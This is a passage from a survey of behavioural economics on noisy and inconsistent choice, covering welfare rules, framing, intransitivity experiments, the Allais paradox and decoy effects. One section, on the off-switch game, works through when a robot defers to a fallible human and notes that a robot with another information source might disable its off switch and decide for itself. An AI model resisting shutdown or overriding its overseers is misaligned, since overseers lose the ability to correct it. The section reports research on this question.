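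The rule works well for the keyboard buyer whose offers move towards the last number she heard. Apart from random variation, she offers about $19 after 00 and about $44 after 99. An adviser can conclude that she is better off with the keyboard at $15 and without it at $50. At $30 her choices conflict, and the adviser has no basis for overruling either. Bernheim and Rangel proved that the rule never ranks options in a circle, and that any other rule that never overrules a choice settles fewer comparisons.

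Bernheim and Rangel's argument for treating the number as a frame also bears on the idea that the keyboard is really worth more to her after a high number. If we described what she buys as "a keyboard chosen by her just after hearing 80", her choices would be perfectly consistent, but they couldn't guide anyone acting for her, because a keyboard chosen by someone else wouldn't fit that description. Hunger and moods are different because they affect how she experiences an option whoever chose it, so they count them as part of what makes an option good for her.

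This distinction helps only when the adviser knows what caused the variation. Noise with no known cause is the hardest case for the rule. A Boltzmann-rational person sometimes picks each option, so if all her choices count, no option ever qualifies as better than another under the rule. Bernheim and Rangel show that the rule comes close to the ordinary welfare standard when everything a person picks is nearly as good as her best option, but a rare and serious mistake doesn't meet that condition.

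Their best reply is that an adviser may discard some choices if there is evidence that the person misunderstood her options. American visitors to Britain sometimes step into the road after looking only to the left, though they know the traffic comes from the right. An adviser can set those choices aside and rely on the ones the visitors make when they notice the traffic. The evidence might be a failed test of knowledge, a brain scan or the person's own admission. Such evidence could show that the tea drinker was too sleepy to read the tin, but it would not help with choices of coffee that have no detectable cause.

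### People whose choices do not depend on the frame

*Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2018) raises two objections to Bernheim and Rangel's rule. Observers often see each person under only one frame, so they can't tell whose choices would conflict across frames. The rule also reveals nothing about the preferences of people whose choices depend on the frame.

Goldin and Reck imagine an internet company that wants to use its customers' data. When customers must opt in, 40% allow it, and when they must opt out, 65% allow it and 35% refuse. Suppose the company assigns customers to the two policies at random, and that nobody rejects an option because it is the default. Then anyone who chooses against the default would have made the same choice under the other policy. So 40% of customers would always allow the use of their data, 35% would always refuse, and 25%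 would follow whichever default they were given. If the 75% who choose consistently choose what they want, 53% of them (0.40/0.75) want to share their data.

The preferences of the other 25% are unknown, so the proportion of all customers who want to share is between 40% (if none of that group do) and 65% (if all of them do). Without the assumption that defaults influence everyone in the same direction, it could be anywhere from 5% to 100%.

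The consistent customers may also be unusual. If people who dislike sharing feel more strongly about it, they will try harder to refuse, and the 53% will be too low for customers as a whole. Goldin and Reck suggest comparing people with similar characteristics, or varying something like time pressure, which makes people more likely to follow the default but doesn't change what they want. They conclude from data on workplace pensions that, under plausible assumptions, most employees prefer to enrol, though those likely to leave the firm within two years more often prefer not to.

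Noise causes a different problem, because a person who chooses at random often chooses against the default. Suppose 30% of the customers toss a coin under either policy. Half of them, 15% of all customers, allow the use of their data under opt-in, and the same number refuse under opt-out. The consistent customers are then the 25% who want to share and the 20% who don't, so 56% of them want to share, but the coin tossers pull the estimate towards one half, to 53%.

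Goldin and Reck's method fails if everyone has the same bias under both defaults. Employees who give too little weight to the future might refuse a pension whichever way the form is worded, and the method would record this as what they want. Goldin and Reck acknowledge the problem and propose collecting more kinds of choices. If employees also made the decision well in advance, an observer could compare the early and late choices to estimate how impatient they are. But the observer would first have to suspect that particular bias.

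### Whether there is an inner preference to recover

So far the adviser has assumed that a person who makes mistakes has some preference she would act on if she made none. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) argue in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* that this assumption often has no basis. They say that economists who make it picture a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell.

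In one experiment, students who had just received a coffee mug asked a median of $7.12 to give it up, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Having just been given a mug seems a poor reason to value it more than twice as highly. But the experiment doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

Infante and colleagues also imagine Joe, who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is at the front of the counter. SuperReasoner is Joe with unlimited attention, information, intelligence and self-control. He knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. If those facts don't settle which is better for him, he still feels Joe's pull towards whatever is at the front, and he breaks no rule of reasoning by following it. Correcting Joe's errors would then leave his choices just as dependent on the display. (People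 who rate a chatbot's answers may be in a similar position, if they form a preference only when someone asks for one.)

Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes, such as paying more than necessary for the same electricity because the tariffs are confusing. Bernheim's *In defense of behavioral welfare economics* (2021) replies to Sugden's later version of the critique. Sugden's *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage* describes the defence as saying that Bernheim and Rangel's approach corrects only errors of fact or logic, never a person's judgement of what matters to her. For example, Norma picks a yellow box because she wrongly remembers that it contains bananas. It contains pears, and if she had looked, she would have taken the red box, which contains apples. Giving her the red box corrects an error of fact and requires no theory of an inner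 agent.

Sugden accepts this example but not a harder one, in which people value the same investment differently depending on whether they read its final payout or its rate of return. Bernheim and his co-authors treat the valuation based on the payout as correct if the person misunderstands compound interest. Sugden replies that the payout and the rate are like two languages, neither more correct than the other, and that someone untrained in finance may have no underlying valuation of the investment. *The Econ within or the Econ above* defends correcting people's preferences on other grounds, arguing that advisers can use coherence as the standard without assuming that a rational reasoner exists inside the person.

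That standard could show that Joe's choices are inconsistent, but not which of them to change. For someone like him, neither column of the table for A and B applies. He has no fixed −0.8 to misperceive, and how strongly a display attracts him may not measure how much he will enjoy the cake. Sugden proposes valuing people's opportunities instead, much as a 30-year-old can want a larger pension without knowing how she will spend it. This avoids guessing at hidden preferences, but it also means leaving A on the menu for someone who has a fixed preference for B and keeps failing to choose it.

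### When a machine should defer to someone who errs

A machine that helps people faces the adviser's problem whenever someone tries to stop it. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues study a robot that wants what is best for a human but doesn't know how much utility $U$ a possible action would give her. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off. Her utility is 0 if the robot is switched off.

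If the human always allows good actions and stops bad ones, waiting is never worse than the alternatives. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, because it learns which from her decision. But if the robot is certain of $U$, it has nothing to learn from her, and any chance that she will make a mistake makes waiting worse.

Between these extremes, the answer depends on how reliable the human is. Suppose the action is worth either +1 or −1, the robot is 80% sure that it is worth +1, and the human decides correctly with probability $q$. Acting at once is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average. Waiting is worth

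$$0.8q - 0.2(1-q) = q - 0.2$$

so the robot should wait only if $q$ is above 0.8. With these equal stakes, it should defer exactly when she is more likely to be right than it is. If its designers assume that she is Boltzmann-rational with a β of 2, they put $q$ at 0.88 and the robot waits. If they assume a β of 0.85, they put $q$ at 0.70 and the robot overrides her, however reliable she really is.

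Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general condition for a robot whose belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Let $\pi(U)$ be the probability that the human allows the action, and let $C$ be the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The advantage of waiting is

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,E[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\,P(C)$$

The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how strongly her decision responds to the action's real value. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if the off switch were triggered at random. In the paper's example, the second term is larger for a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, so the car should not offer the child an off switch.

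Designers could make a robot more deferential by making it less certain, but too much uncertainty makes it less useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had, and adding more uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from. Their result also assumes that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. If the robot had another source, it might disable its off switch, learn more and then decide for itself.

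A robot that helps the person in the first table should let her choose if its designers treat her draws as tastes, but give her B every time if they treat them as misperceptions. Assistance games, which include the off-switch game, usually assume that the human knows her own reward function. *Learning (meta-)preferences* objects that people's stated and revealed preferences often conflict, as they may for an addict, and that nothing in the games' design favours either kind.

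Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) argue in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) unrealistically represents an irrational human as one who picks the worst option. In their model, the human's limits are milder and the robot learns her utilities from her earlier choices. They prove that the robot always stays under the supervision of a rational human, but stays under the supervision of a boundedly rational one only if it accounts for its uncertainty about her utilities.

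They also prove that a person who must choose between options she cannot compare will look boundedly rational to the robot, because she may choose differently each time. A robot that mistakes these reversals for errors will have less reason to defer to her.

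## Experiments on repeated choices between two options

If a person is inconsistent because her preferences vary, but her preferences are coherent at every moment, her choices between pairs must fit some mixture of rankings. For up to five options, this means her choices must obey the triangle inequality. Psychologists have spent more than fifty years designing gambles that might make people's preferences incoherent.

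### Tversky's gambles

In 1969 Amos Tversky built five gambles for which he expected some people to choose in a circle:

| Gamble | Prize | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| a | $5.00 | 7/24 |
| b | $4.75 | 8/24 |
| c | $4.50 | 9/24 |
| d | $4.25 | 10/24 |
| e | $4.00 | 11/24 |

Tversky showed each gamble as a wheel of chance, with the winning part shaded and the prize printed above it, so people could not calculate what a gamble was worth on average. The shaded parts of neighbouring gambles looked almost the same, so he expected people to go by the prize and choose a over b, b over c, c over d and d over e. The difference in shading between a and e was easy to see, so he expected them to choose e over a.

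He had in mind a lexicographic semiorder, a rule that *Rationality or Irrationality of Preferences?* (Guo, 2018) sets out step by step. The chooser first compares the chances of winning, and takes the better chance if the difference exceeds some threshold, such as 3.5/24. Otherwise she compares the prizes. Only a and e have chances of winning that differ by more than 3.5/24, so her choices form a circle even if she never makes a random slip.

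Tversky screened 18 volunteers and kept the eight who seemed most prone to circular choices. Each of them chose 20 times from each of the ten pairs of gambles. Their choices from the same pair varied, so he took a person to prefer whichever gamble she chose more than half the time. Some of the eight violated weak stochastic transitivity, which requires anyone who chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, to choose A over C at least half the time.

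### Why a majority cycle proves little

Rankings that vary can produce a circle of majorities, as the section on theorems showed. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) gives the example of an adviser who always picks the meeting place nearer to her classroom. She teaches next to a different one of three meeting places on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays, so her choices between pairs of them go in a circle, and her student begins to doubt her rationality.

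A violation of weak stochastic transitivity therefore counts against a fixed ranking with symmetric errors, but it is no evidence against rankings that vary.

Chance can also produce majority cycles. Tversky's participants had to pick a gamble even if they were indifferent. Someone who tossed a coin for every choice between two of five gambles would show at least one majority cycle about 88% of the time (ignoring ties), because only 120 of the 1,024 possible sets of winners for the ten pairs form a ranking. Iverson and Falmagne redid Tversky's statistics in 1985 and found that only one of the violations was significant. Regenwetter and colleagues counted 110 later studies that still credited Tversky with showing that people violate transitivity or rational choice.

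### Testing for varying rankings

Regenwetter and colleagues tested the triangle inequalities directly. Six of Tversky's eight participants broke at least one of the 20 inequalities, but only one did so by more than chance could explain. Counting broken inequalities is misleading because one participant broke six, all so slightly that the *p*-value was 0.34, while another broke only one and had a *p*-value of 0.20.

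They then ran the experiment again with 18 students and no screening. They used three sets of five gambles: Tversky's, with the prizes raised to 2007 prices, a set in which every gamble was worth $8.80 on average, and a set that paid in gift certificates, such as one for about 40 movie rentals. Each student chose 20 times from every pair in every set. Other gambles, included to make earlier answers harder to remember, brought each student's total to 818 choices. At the end, each student played one random choice for real.

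This gave 54 sets of data, three from each student. Only two violated the triangle inequalities significantly, both from the same student, and chance alone would produce about that many. (The paper's table lists 36 of the 54 as perfect fits, although its text gives 23.)

The inequalities are hard to satisfy by accident. For five options, Si calculated that only 4.8% of all possible choice probabilities fit a mixture of consistent choosers. So the students' inconsistency could well come from random draws among coherent rankings. But it could also come from errors, since a person with one fixed ranking who trembles, or who follows the Boltzmann formula, would satisfy the same inequalities. The result doesn't rule out Tversky's rule either, because Guo found that mixtures of lexicographic semiorders also fit Tversky's data and the students' cash choices fairly well.

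An experiment on people with brain damage suggests that a person's choices can be inconsistent but still coherent. Participants chose 15 times between the same pairs of artworks, brands or gambles. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* reports that the choices of most participants, including everyone with ventromedial frontal damage, fitted a probabilistic model of transitive choice.

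### Are repeated choices independent?

The psychologist Michael Birnbaum agrees that there is little evidence for the cycles Tversky described, but thinks that the triangle inequality has the same weakness as the test it replaced. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, imagines someone who answers the same three questions in each of 100 blocks. In 66 blocks she chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, and in the other 34 she makes the opposite choices, so her answers form a cycle in every block. Yet overall she chooses A over B 66% of the time, B over C 66% and A over C 34%, and these numbers satisfy the triangle inequality, since 0.66 + 0.66 − 0.34 is 0.98. A researcher can see the cycles only by looking at her answers block by block.

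Birnbaum also doubts the statistical test's assumption that every answer is an independent draw from probabilities that never change. For 15 of the 18 students, blocks of answers were less similar the further apart they were in time, as if the students' preferences had drifted. In another experiment, by Birnbaum and Bahra, a few people followed one ranking perfectly through at least two blocks of 20 choices, and later followed the reverse ranking just as perfectly. Independent draws would almost never produce this, and neither would random slips around a fixed ranking. This is the clearest sign in these experiments that preferences themselves vary, though slowly rather than from one question to the next.

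In *Reply*, Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013) defended the assumption that repeated choices are independent. They counted how often each student switched between successive presentations of the same pair, and rejected independence in about 3% of 540 tests, fewer than the 5% expected by chance. They also showed that two tests Birnbaum published in 2012 have unknown false-alarm rates. Birnbaum had applied these tests to a third of the data, and the results did not replicate in the rest.

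Counting switches is a weak way to detect drift, however. Suppose a student's chance of picking one gamble falls steadily from 80% to 20% over the 20 presentations. She will switch about 8.4 times on average, against 9.5 for someone who picks each gamble half the time throughout. That difference is only half the standard error of about 2.2, so neither side's evidence is conclusive. Drift would not violate the triangle inequality, because an average of changing mixtures of rankings is still a mixture of rankings. But it would make the statistics less trustworthy, and it could hide a period in which someone chose A over B, B over C, and C over A.

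### The true-and-error model

Birnbaum's alternative is to ask each question twice within a block and use the reversals to measure error. In his true-and-error model, a person's true preferences stay fixed during a block, but she makes independent errors. Suppose a fraction $p$ of people truly prefer a safe gamble to a risky one, and everyone answers wrongly with probability $e$, which is below one half. Then

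$$P(\text{safe both times}) = p(1-e)^2 + (1-p)e^2$$

$$P(\text{different answers}) = 2e(1-e)$$

We can calculate the error rate $e$ from the rate of reversals alone. In one experiment, 327 people chose twice between the same two gambles, and 71 of them (22%) gave different answers, which implies an error rate of 12%. Another 181 chose the safe gamble both times and 75 chose the risky one both times, so about 72% truly preferred the safe gamble. With three pairs of gambles, we can use the same method to estimate how many people have truly circular preferences. For one set of three gambles like Tversky's, the estimate was about 1%.

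The model can also sensibly explain why people sometimes choose dominated gambles. If 18% of people reverse their answers when one gamble is plainly better than another, the error rate is 10%. People should then choose the worse gamble about 10% of the time, even if nobody wants less money.

But the reversals count as errors only because the model assumes that preferences cannot change within a block. Someone whose tastes changed between the two presentations could give the same answers. Birnbaum notes that when everyone has the same true preferences, the model makes exactly the same predictions as one in which people never err and draw new preferences for every question. Asking twice can therefore distinguish lasting differences in preference from brief fluctuations, but it can't show whether the fluctuations are mistakes.

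### Circles that survive the correction for error

David Butler and Ganna Pogrebna looked for circular preferences with a different recipe. In a study published in 2018, they gave 100 people 11 sets of three gambles. In one set, each gamble had three equally likely prizes, in pounds:

- X: 15, 15 or 3
- Y: 10, 10 or 10
- Z: 27, 5 or 5

Gamble X pays more than Y with probability 2/3, Y pays more than Z with probability 2/3, and Z pays more than X with probability 5/9. Someone who always takes the gamble more likely to pay more will therefore choose X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X. Everyone answered each question twice and ranked the three gambles between the first and second answers.

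*Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model* (Birnbaum, 2020) found convincing evidence in three of the 11 sets that some people truly prefer Y to X, Z to Y and X to Z, a circle in the opposite direction to the one expected. The estimated shares of such people were 51%, 34% and 38%. In the set above, 26 people chose this way both times, and nobody chose in the expected direction both times. The pattern fits regret theory, in which people give extra weight to large differences between what they get and what they could have had.

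The true-and-error model fits that set badly. Between the rounds, 33 people stopped choosing in this circle and only 13 started. Still, Birnbaum's published counts allow a check that does not depend on the model. In the first round, 77 people chose Y over X, 75 chose Z over Y and 85 chose X over Z. Any one ranking agrees with at most two of those three choices, so in a mixture of rankings the three percentages can add up to at most 200, but here they add up to 237. Differences between people cannot explain this, and neither can moods if people have a ranking in each mood. Errors could raise the limit to 250, but only if people chose against their own ranking almost half the time on one of the pairs.

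In the second round the percentages were 66, 50 and 59, which add up to 175 and so are consistent with a mixture of rankings. Ranking the gambles may have made some people notice that their earlier choices formed a cycle. If so, they treated those choices as mistakes, and an observer who described the choices as varying preferences would have disagreed with the people who made them.

Butler (2020), in *Intransitive preferences or choice errors?*, accepted the reanalysis as largely consistent with the original findings, and accepted that the evidence was better for regret. The design had pulled in both directions, so Butler and Pogrebna had not committed themselves to either. Butler does not regard all such circles as errors, though. Someone who wants the better chance of winning more in each comparison will do worse by that standard if she forces her choices into a ranking. (Response times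 offer another way to look for circular preferences, which a later section takes up.)

### One noisy chooser or many different ones

Few experiments ask each person the same question 20 times. Researchers more often pool the answers of many people, so differences between people can look like noise or incoherence. Si examined this problem with data from an experiment by John Clithero, in which 31 people each chose once between each pair of 17 snacks. The KitKat figures in the section on theorems, which a mixture of four rankings reproduced, come from this experiment.

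KitKat beat M&M's and M&M's beat fruit snacks, so if the group were a single chooser whose consistency depended only on differences in utility, KitKat should have beaten fruit snacks by at least as much as it beat M&M's. But KitKat won 61% of choices against fruit snacks and 84% against M&M's. Of the 680 possible sets of three snacks, 42% broke this rule, as did 99% of the sets of five. A single chooser who finds some pairs harder to compare than others could account for most of these violations, but not for those in 4% of the sets of three and 26% of the sets of five. For instance, M&M's beat fruit snacks, fruit snacks beat Reese's, and Reese's beat M&M's, each with 58% of choices.

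Si's alternative allows people to differ from one another but assumes that each person is consistent. The test measures how far the pooled percentages are from the nearest ones such a population could produce, and uses resampling to judge whether chance could explain the distance. The percentages for every set of three, four or five snacks fitted exactly.

The other data set came from a vision experiment in which people judged which of two distorted images looked more like the original. The researchers collected 40 answers to each of 4,800 questions. About 30% of sets of three images broke the rule for a single chooser, but only 0.1% were incompatible with a mixed population. Even among sets of five, less than 1% were incompatible with a mixed population. Si's mixed-population explanation was also less likely to fit by chance, because for five options it allows only 4.8% of all possible patterns,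 while a single chooser with varying difficulty can produce 11.7%.

Clithero's participants also said, ten times for each snack, whether they preferred it to a 3 Musketeers bar. Of the 31 participants, 26 never changed their answer about either fruit snacks or M&M's. Nine of these 26 preferred fruit snacks to the bar and the bar to M&M's, and six had the opposite preferences. This is good evidence that the pooled figures hide real disagreement, but the pooled figures cannot rule out errors as well. The circle of M&M's, fruit snacks and Reese's could come from people who always choose what they prefer, or from three equal groups who do so only 74% of the time.

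### The Allais paradox with noisy choosers

Noise can also make people seem to violate expected utility theory. One example is the common ratio effect, a form of the Allais paradox, in which many people reverse their choice between two options when the chances of winning are divided by the same number. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that 80% of people chose a certain $3,000 over an 80% chance of $4,000, but only 35% chose a 25% chance of $3,000 over a 20% chance of $4,000.

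Suppose that people maximize expected utility but add Boltzmann noise. Dividing both chances of winning by four divides the difference in expected utility by four as well, while the noise stays the same size. If 80% choose the safer option in the first pair, the formula gives

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\ln 4)/4}} \approx 0.59$$

for the second. A fall from 80% to 59% looks like the Allais paradox, but noise is enough to explain it. Noise can also hide a real effect. If only 20% choose the safer option in the first pair, the same arithmetic predicts 41% in the second, which could cancel a true shift towards the riskier one.

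If the utility function itself varies instead, dividing the chances by four should leave the percentage unchanged, because each function drawn still satisfies expected utility. A fall from 80% to 59% would then refute the theory. Echenique and Tserenjigmid prefer this version, partly because adding separate noise to each gamble gives a person preferences that almost never satisfy expected utility at any given moment.

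In 2024 Christina McGranaghan and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by asking for valuations instead of choices. For Kahneman and Tversky's example, people would state the certain sum that is as good as an 80% chance of $4,000, and the prize that makes a 25% chance of winning it as good as a 20% chance of $4,000. Under expected utility without noise, the two amounts are equal. The researchers found no systematic difference between them in the aggregate data, although individuals varied a lot.

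Echenique and Tserenjigmid reply that noise distorts valuations too. Suppose someone's utility is the square root of the money she wins, and she is asked what sure amount is as good as an 80% chance of $100. The gamble's expected utility is 8, so without noise she would name $64. If noise adds or subtracts 1 with equal probability, she names $81 or $49, for an average of $65. Now suppose both chances are a quarter as large, so she names the prize that would make a 25% chance of winning it as good as a 20% chance of $100. Noise of the same size shifts the utility of the amount she names by four times as much, so she names $144 or $16, for an average of $80. She seems to show the Allais paradox, though she departs from expected utility only because of noise. Echenique and Tserenjigmid prove that, with a suitable attitude to risk and suitable noise, any pair of positive average valuations is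 compatible with expected utility. Counting how many people give a higher value in the second case avoids this problem, but the count can mislead if a person's errors in the two valuations are related.

They recommend a stricter test of choices, which rejects expected utility only if the majority switches to the other option. The usual symmetric noise can pull a share of 80% down towards 50% but never below it, so it cannot explain the 35% that Kahneman and Tversky found. In a survey of 143 earlier studies, the share choosing the safer option fell in 79%, but the majority switched in the expected direction in only 41% and in the opposite direction in 7%. In the experiments by McGranaghan and colleagues, the majority switched in each direction 10% of the time.

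This test can still go wrong when people differ. For example, two thirds of a group might truly prefer the safer option in both pairs, but never err in the first pair and choose at random in the second. The group's share would then fall from 67% to 33%, even though people violate expected utility only by mistake. McGranaghan and colleagues pointed out that this kind of noise could account for most of the earlier studies. But noise this flexible could also account for almost any other result, so a test that allows for it can miss a real effect. Echenique and Tserenjigmid simulated choosers who do have the effect because they follow prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's main rival to expected utility. A test that allowed for such noise detected the effect in 3 of 10,000 simulations, while the majority test detected it in 9,727.

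The choice of gambles probably explains much of the remaining disagreement. Earlier researchers mostly used guaranteed sums worth between 75% and 100% of the gamble's average payoff, where a reversal is most likely. When Echenique and Tserenjigmid simulated a prospect-theory chooser facing every combination of a range of prizes and probabilities, only 10.5% produced the effect. The Allais paradox therefore seems to be a real departure from expected utility that appears in a fairly small range of gambles, where noise alone explains it poorly.

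### Switching on purpose

All these experiments are designed to keep people from noticing that a question is repeated. Agranov and Ortoleva also repeated some questions far apart, but they asked some several times in a row and told people in advance that they would. They wanted to distinguish between random expected utility, mistakes and deliberate randomization.

Agranov and Ortoleva (2022) recall in *Revealed Preferences for Randomization* that 71% of people gave different answers to the same question even when the repetitions came in a row. Almost all the switching occurred in hard questions, where neither option was clearly better. People who switched when the repetitions came in a row also tended to switch when they were far apart, so switching in the two cases may have a similar source.

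This switching is hard to explain as a slip. A person who knows she has just answered the same question can be consistent by repeating her answer. She may be unsure what she wants, but she has not misread the question or forgotten what she said. Varying preferences do not explain the switching well either, because her tastes would have to change within moments, with nothing new to change them, and mainly when the question was hard.

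Deliberate randomization explains it more easily. If only one of her answers will count, mixing answers amounts to choosing a lottery between the two options. Someone who maximizes expected utility gains nothing from this, since the lottery can't beat the better option. But a person who wants to hedge, or who cannot compare the options, may prefer the mixture to either one. In a later experiment, *Ranges of Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2023) let people randomize openly while one option stayed fixed and the other varied. Most people randomized in most questions, over very wide ranges of values. Exact indifference cannot explain that, because a person can be exactly indifferent at only one value of the varying option.

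Researchers still dispute why people choose mixtures. In *Motivating Mixtures*, Adeney designed an experiment to separate the leading explanations and found that ordinary stochastic choice accounted for most of the mixtures. A taste for hedging and an inability to compare the options accounted for few. On this evidence, some people who seem to want a mixture may be choosing noisily, even when a mixture is itself offered.

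If some people switch on purpose, both of the usual models describe them wrongly. The true-and-error model would treat a hedger's switches as errors, since they occur within a single block. A random utility model could fit her 50:50 record perfectly by assuming that her tastes change from one answer to the next. An adviser who relied on the true-and-error model would choose the same option for her every time, which would deny her the mixture she wanted. One who relied on the random utility model would rightly let her keep choosing, but would wrongly expect her to be just as happy if someone could tell which option she was in the mood for each time and give it to her.

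## Experiments on adding a third option

Under any mixture of rankings, adding an option can't raise the share of choices that go to an existing one. This rule, called regularity, also holds for someone with fixed preferences who follows the Boltzmann formula or sometimes picks at random, so choices that obey it don't favour varying tastes over error. Tests on pairs need three percentages and a long chain of statistics to rule out a mixture of rankings. Tests that add a third option need only two percentages, how often people choose A without the extra option and how often they choose A when it is available.

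### Three effects on one shelf

Suppose a shop sells a six-pack of beer for $1.80 with a quality rating of 50 out of 100, and another for $2.60 with a rating of 70. Half the customers buy each. The shop then adds a third beer, and psychologists have a name for what may happen next:

| Added beer | Effect | Change in sales of the first two | Violates Luce's axiom? | Violates regularity? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
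| $1.80, rated 40 | Attraction | The $1.80 beer rated 50 gains customers | Yes | Yes |
| $3.40, rated 90 | Compromise | The $2.60 beer, now in the middle, does better against the cheaper one | Yes | Only if its share of all sales rises |
| $1.85, rated 51 | Similarity | The $1.80 beer loses more customers than the $2.60 one | Yes | No |

Luce's axiom implies that people choose the first two beers equally often whatever else is on the shelf, so all three effects violate it. The second tin of tea was an example of the similarity effect, which a random utility model can reproduce.

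A mixture of rankings can fit some compromise effects but not others. Suppose the shares become 20% for the cheapest beer, 45% for the middle one and 35% for the most expensive. The middle beer now outsells the cheapest by more than two to one, but its own share has fallen, so a mixture can fit. In that mixture, 30% of customers must rank the most expensive beer first and the middle one last, which is strange for someone who weighs price against quality. If the middle beer's share had risen to 55%, no mixture would fit.

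### The original experiment

In 1977 Luce wrote that regularity was the only general property of choice probabilities that no experiment had disconfirmed. Huber, Payne and Puto then produced the attraction effect in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* (1982). They asked 153 business students to choose among cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, photographic film and television sets, each described by two numbers. The first two beers above and the one rated 40 come from their materials. The beer rated 40 is a decoy, which means that it is worse than one option (the target) but not worse in every respect than the other (the competitor).

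Adding a decoy raised the target's share by 9.2 percentage points on average, and the share rose in 18 of 24 comparisons. For example, a decoy raised the share of students choosing one of the cars from 44% to 66%. Decoys that matched the target on its strong point but were worse on its weak point, like the beer rated 40, added 13 points. Decoys that matched it on its weak point but were worse on its strong point, like a $2.20 beer rated 50, added only 4.

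The effect was much smaller when the same people chose twice. Two weeks later, 93 of the students chose again without the decoys. The target's share was 56% with a decoy and 53% without. Huber and colleagues suggest that many students repeated their earlier answers. That is plausible, but the larger figure still depends on comparisons between different groups of people making hypothetical choices.

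### Beers without numbers

Shoppers rarely see quality as a number. *The Limits of Attraction* (Frederick, Lee and Baskin, 2014) reports 19 studies, each with 68 to 681 people, in which people could taste a drink, look at a photograph of a hotel room or recognise a film. None showed an attraction effect. In one study, people tasted cherry and grape Kool-Aid, and some also tasted the grape at half strength. Adding the half-strength grape lowered the share choosing normal grape from 53% to 39%.

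Most of these studies were too small to be conclusive on their own. If half of people choose the target without a decoy, an experiment needs about 900 people for an 80% chance of detecting a 9-point rise. Across the studies, however, the decoy lowered the target's share about as often as it raised it, which would be surprising if the true effect were a 9-point rise in every study.

Frederick and colleagues also varied the presentation while keeping the options the same. In one study, 507 people chose between a 73% chance of $197 and a 28% chance of $516, and some also saw a decoy offering a 23% chance of $507. When the probabilities were shown as numbers, the decoy raised the share choosing the $516 gamble from 14% to 28%. When they were shown as shaded parts of a wheel, the share was 24% without the decoy and 26% with it. In a larger study, 4,033 web users chose between televisions. The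 decoy drew more people to the television it was meant to favor when picture quality was given as a number, but had no detectable effect when quality was shown with a picture, after a correction for people who seemed to click at random.

Some famous demonstrations also failed to replicate. In *Predictably Irrational*, the psychologist Dan Ariely describes a choice between a web subscription to a magazine and a more expensive one that also included print. Adding a print-only subscription at the higher price raised the share of his students choosing the combined subscription from 32% to 84%. When Frederick and colleagues gave 256 picnickers the same choice, 26% chose the combined subscription when the print-only option was absent and 23% when it was included.

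Yang and Lynn had similar trouble with a set of 91 choice problems. They found a significant attraction effect in 24% of the problems that used only numbers and 4% of the rest, as summarised in *Empirical Validation of the Attraction Effect Using Randomized Field Experiments* (Kato, Hashimoto and Hoshino, 2024). Chance alone could produce the 4% rate.

Huber, Payne and Puto replied in 2014 that the effect occurs only under certain conditions. For instance, people must notice that the target beats the decoy, and must not already have a strong preference between the target and the competitor. Itamar Simonson, who had extended the original work with Tversky, told Louise Lee (2014) that the principle still applies, with some caveats. The conditions are reasonable, and they explain why pictures might weaken the effect, since it is harder to see at a glance that one picture is worse in every way.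 But *A Zero Attraction Effect in Naturalistic Choice* later reported a large experiment on real-world consumer choices that, according to Gaudeul and Crosetto (2019) in *Fast then Slow*, met all the conditions Huber, Payne and Puto had set and still found no attraction effect.

A missing attraction effect doesn't show that people obey regularity, however. The watery grape cost normal grape 14 points. Unless at least 14% of people chose the watery drink, some of those points went to cherry, and cherry's share rose because of an option that had nothing to do with it. No mixture of rankings allows that either. (The fall was not quite statistically significant, so it would be rash to build much on it.)

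### Gambles for real money

Almost all the early evidence came from choices without real incentives. Castillo (2017), in *The attraction effect and its explanations*, cites a review of 52 marketing experiments, only one of which used them. In Castillo's own experiment, 207 people in Nottingham chose between gambles, and at the end each person played one of their chosen gambles with dice. One choice was between an 80% chance of £7 and a 55% chance of £12.50. The third option, a decoy for the safer gamble, was a 75% chance of £6.

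Decoys for the safer gamble raised its share by 5.3 points, mostly because of one of the four pairs of gambles. Decoys for the riskier gamble raised its share by 1 point, which could easily be chance.

Castillo also compared each person's choices when the decoy favoured one gamble with their choices when it favoured the other. On average, 7.2% more people switched in the direction of the decoy than against it, compared with about 24% in an earlier incentivized experiment by Kaisa Herne. Random slips can't explain why more people switched with the decoy than against it, because slips should produce as many switches in one direction as in the other.

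Castillo treats this second comparison as a milder violation of consistency than a violation of regularity, but the two are equivalent when nobody picks the decoys. Regularity means that adding a decoy can't raise either gamble's share. If nobody picks the decoy, the two shares still add up to 100%, so neither can fall either, and each gamble's share must be the same with either decoy. If a few people do pick decoys, the shares can differ by no more than the percentage who do so. Castillo's participants picked decoys 10 times in 5,794 choices, so a gap of 7 points is far more than any mixture of rankings could produce.

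The effect is real, but most participants didn't show it. Castillo classed 100 of the 207 participants as consistent because they chose the same gamble all or nearly all of the time, whichever decoy they saw. Another 68 changed their choices with the decoy when one gamble clearly dominated it.

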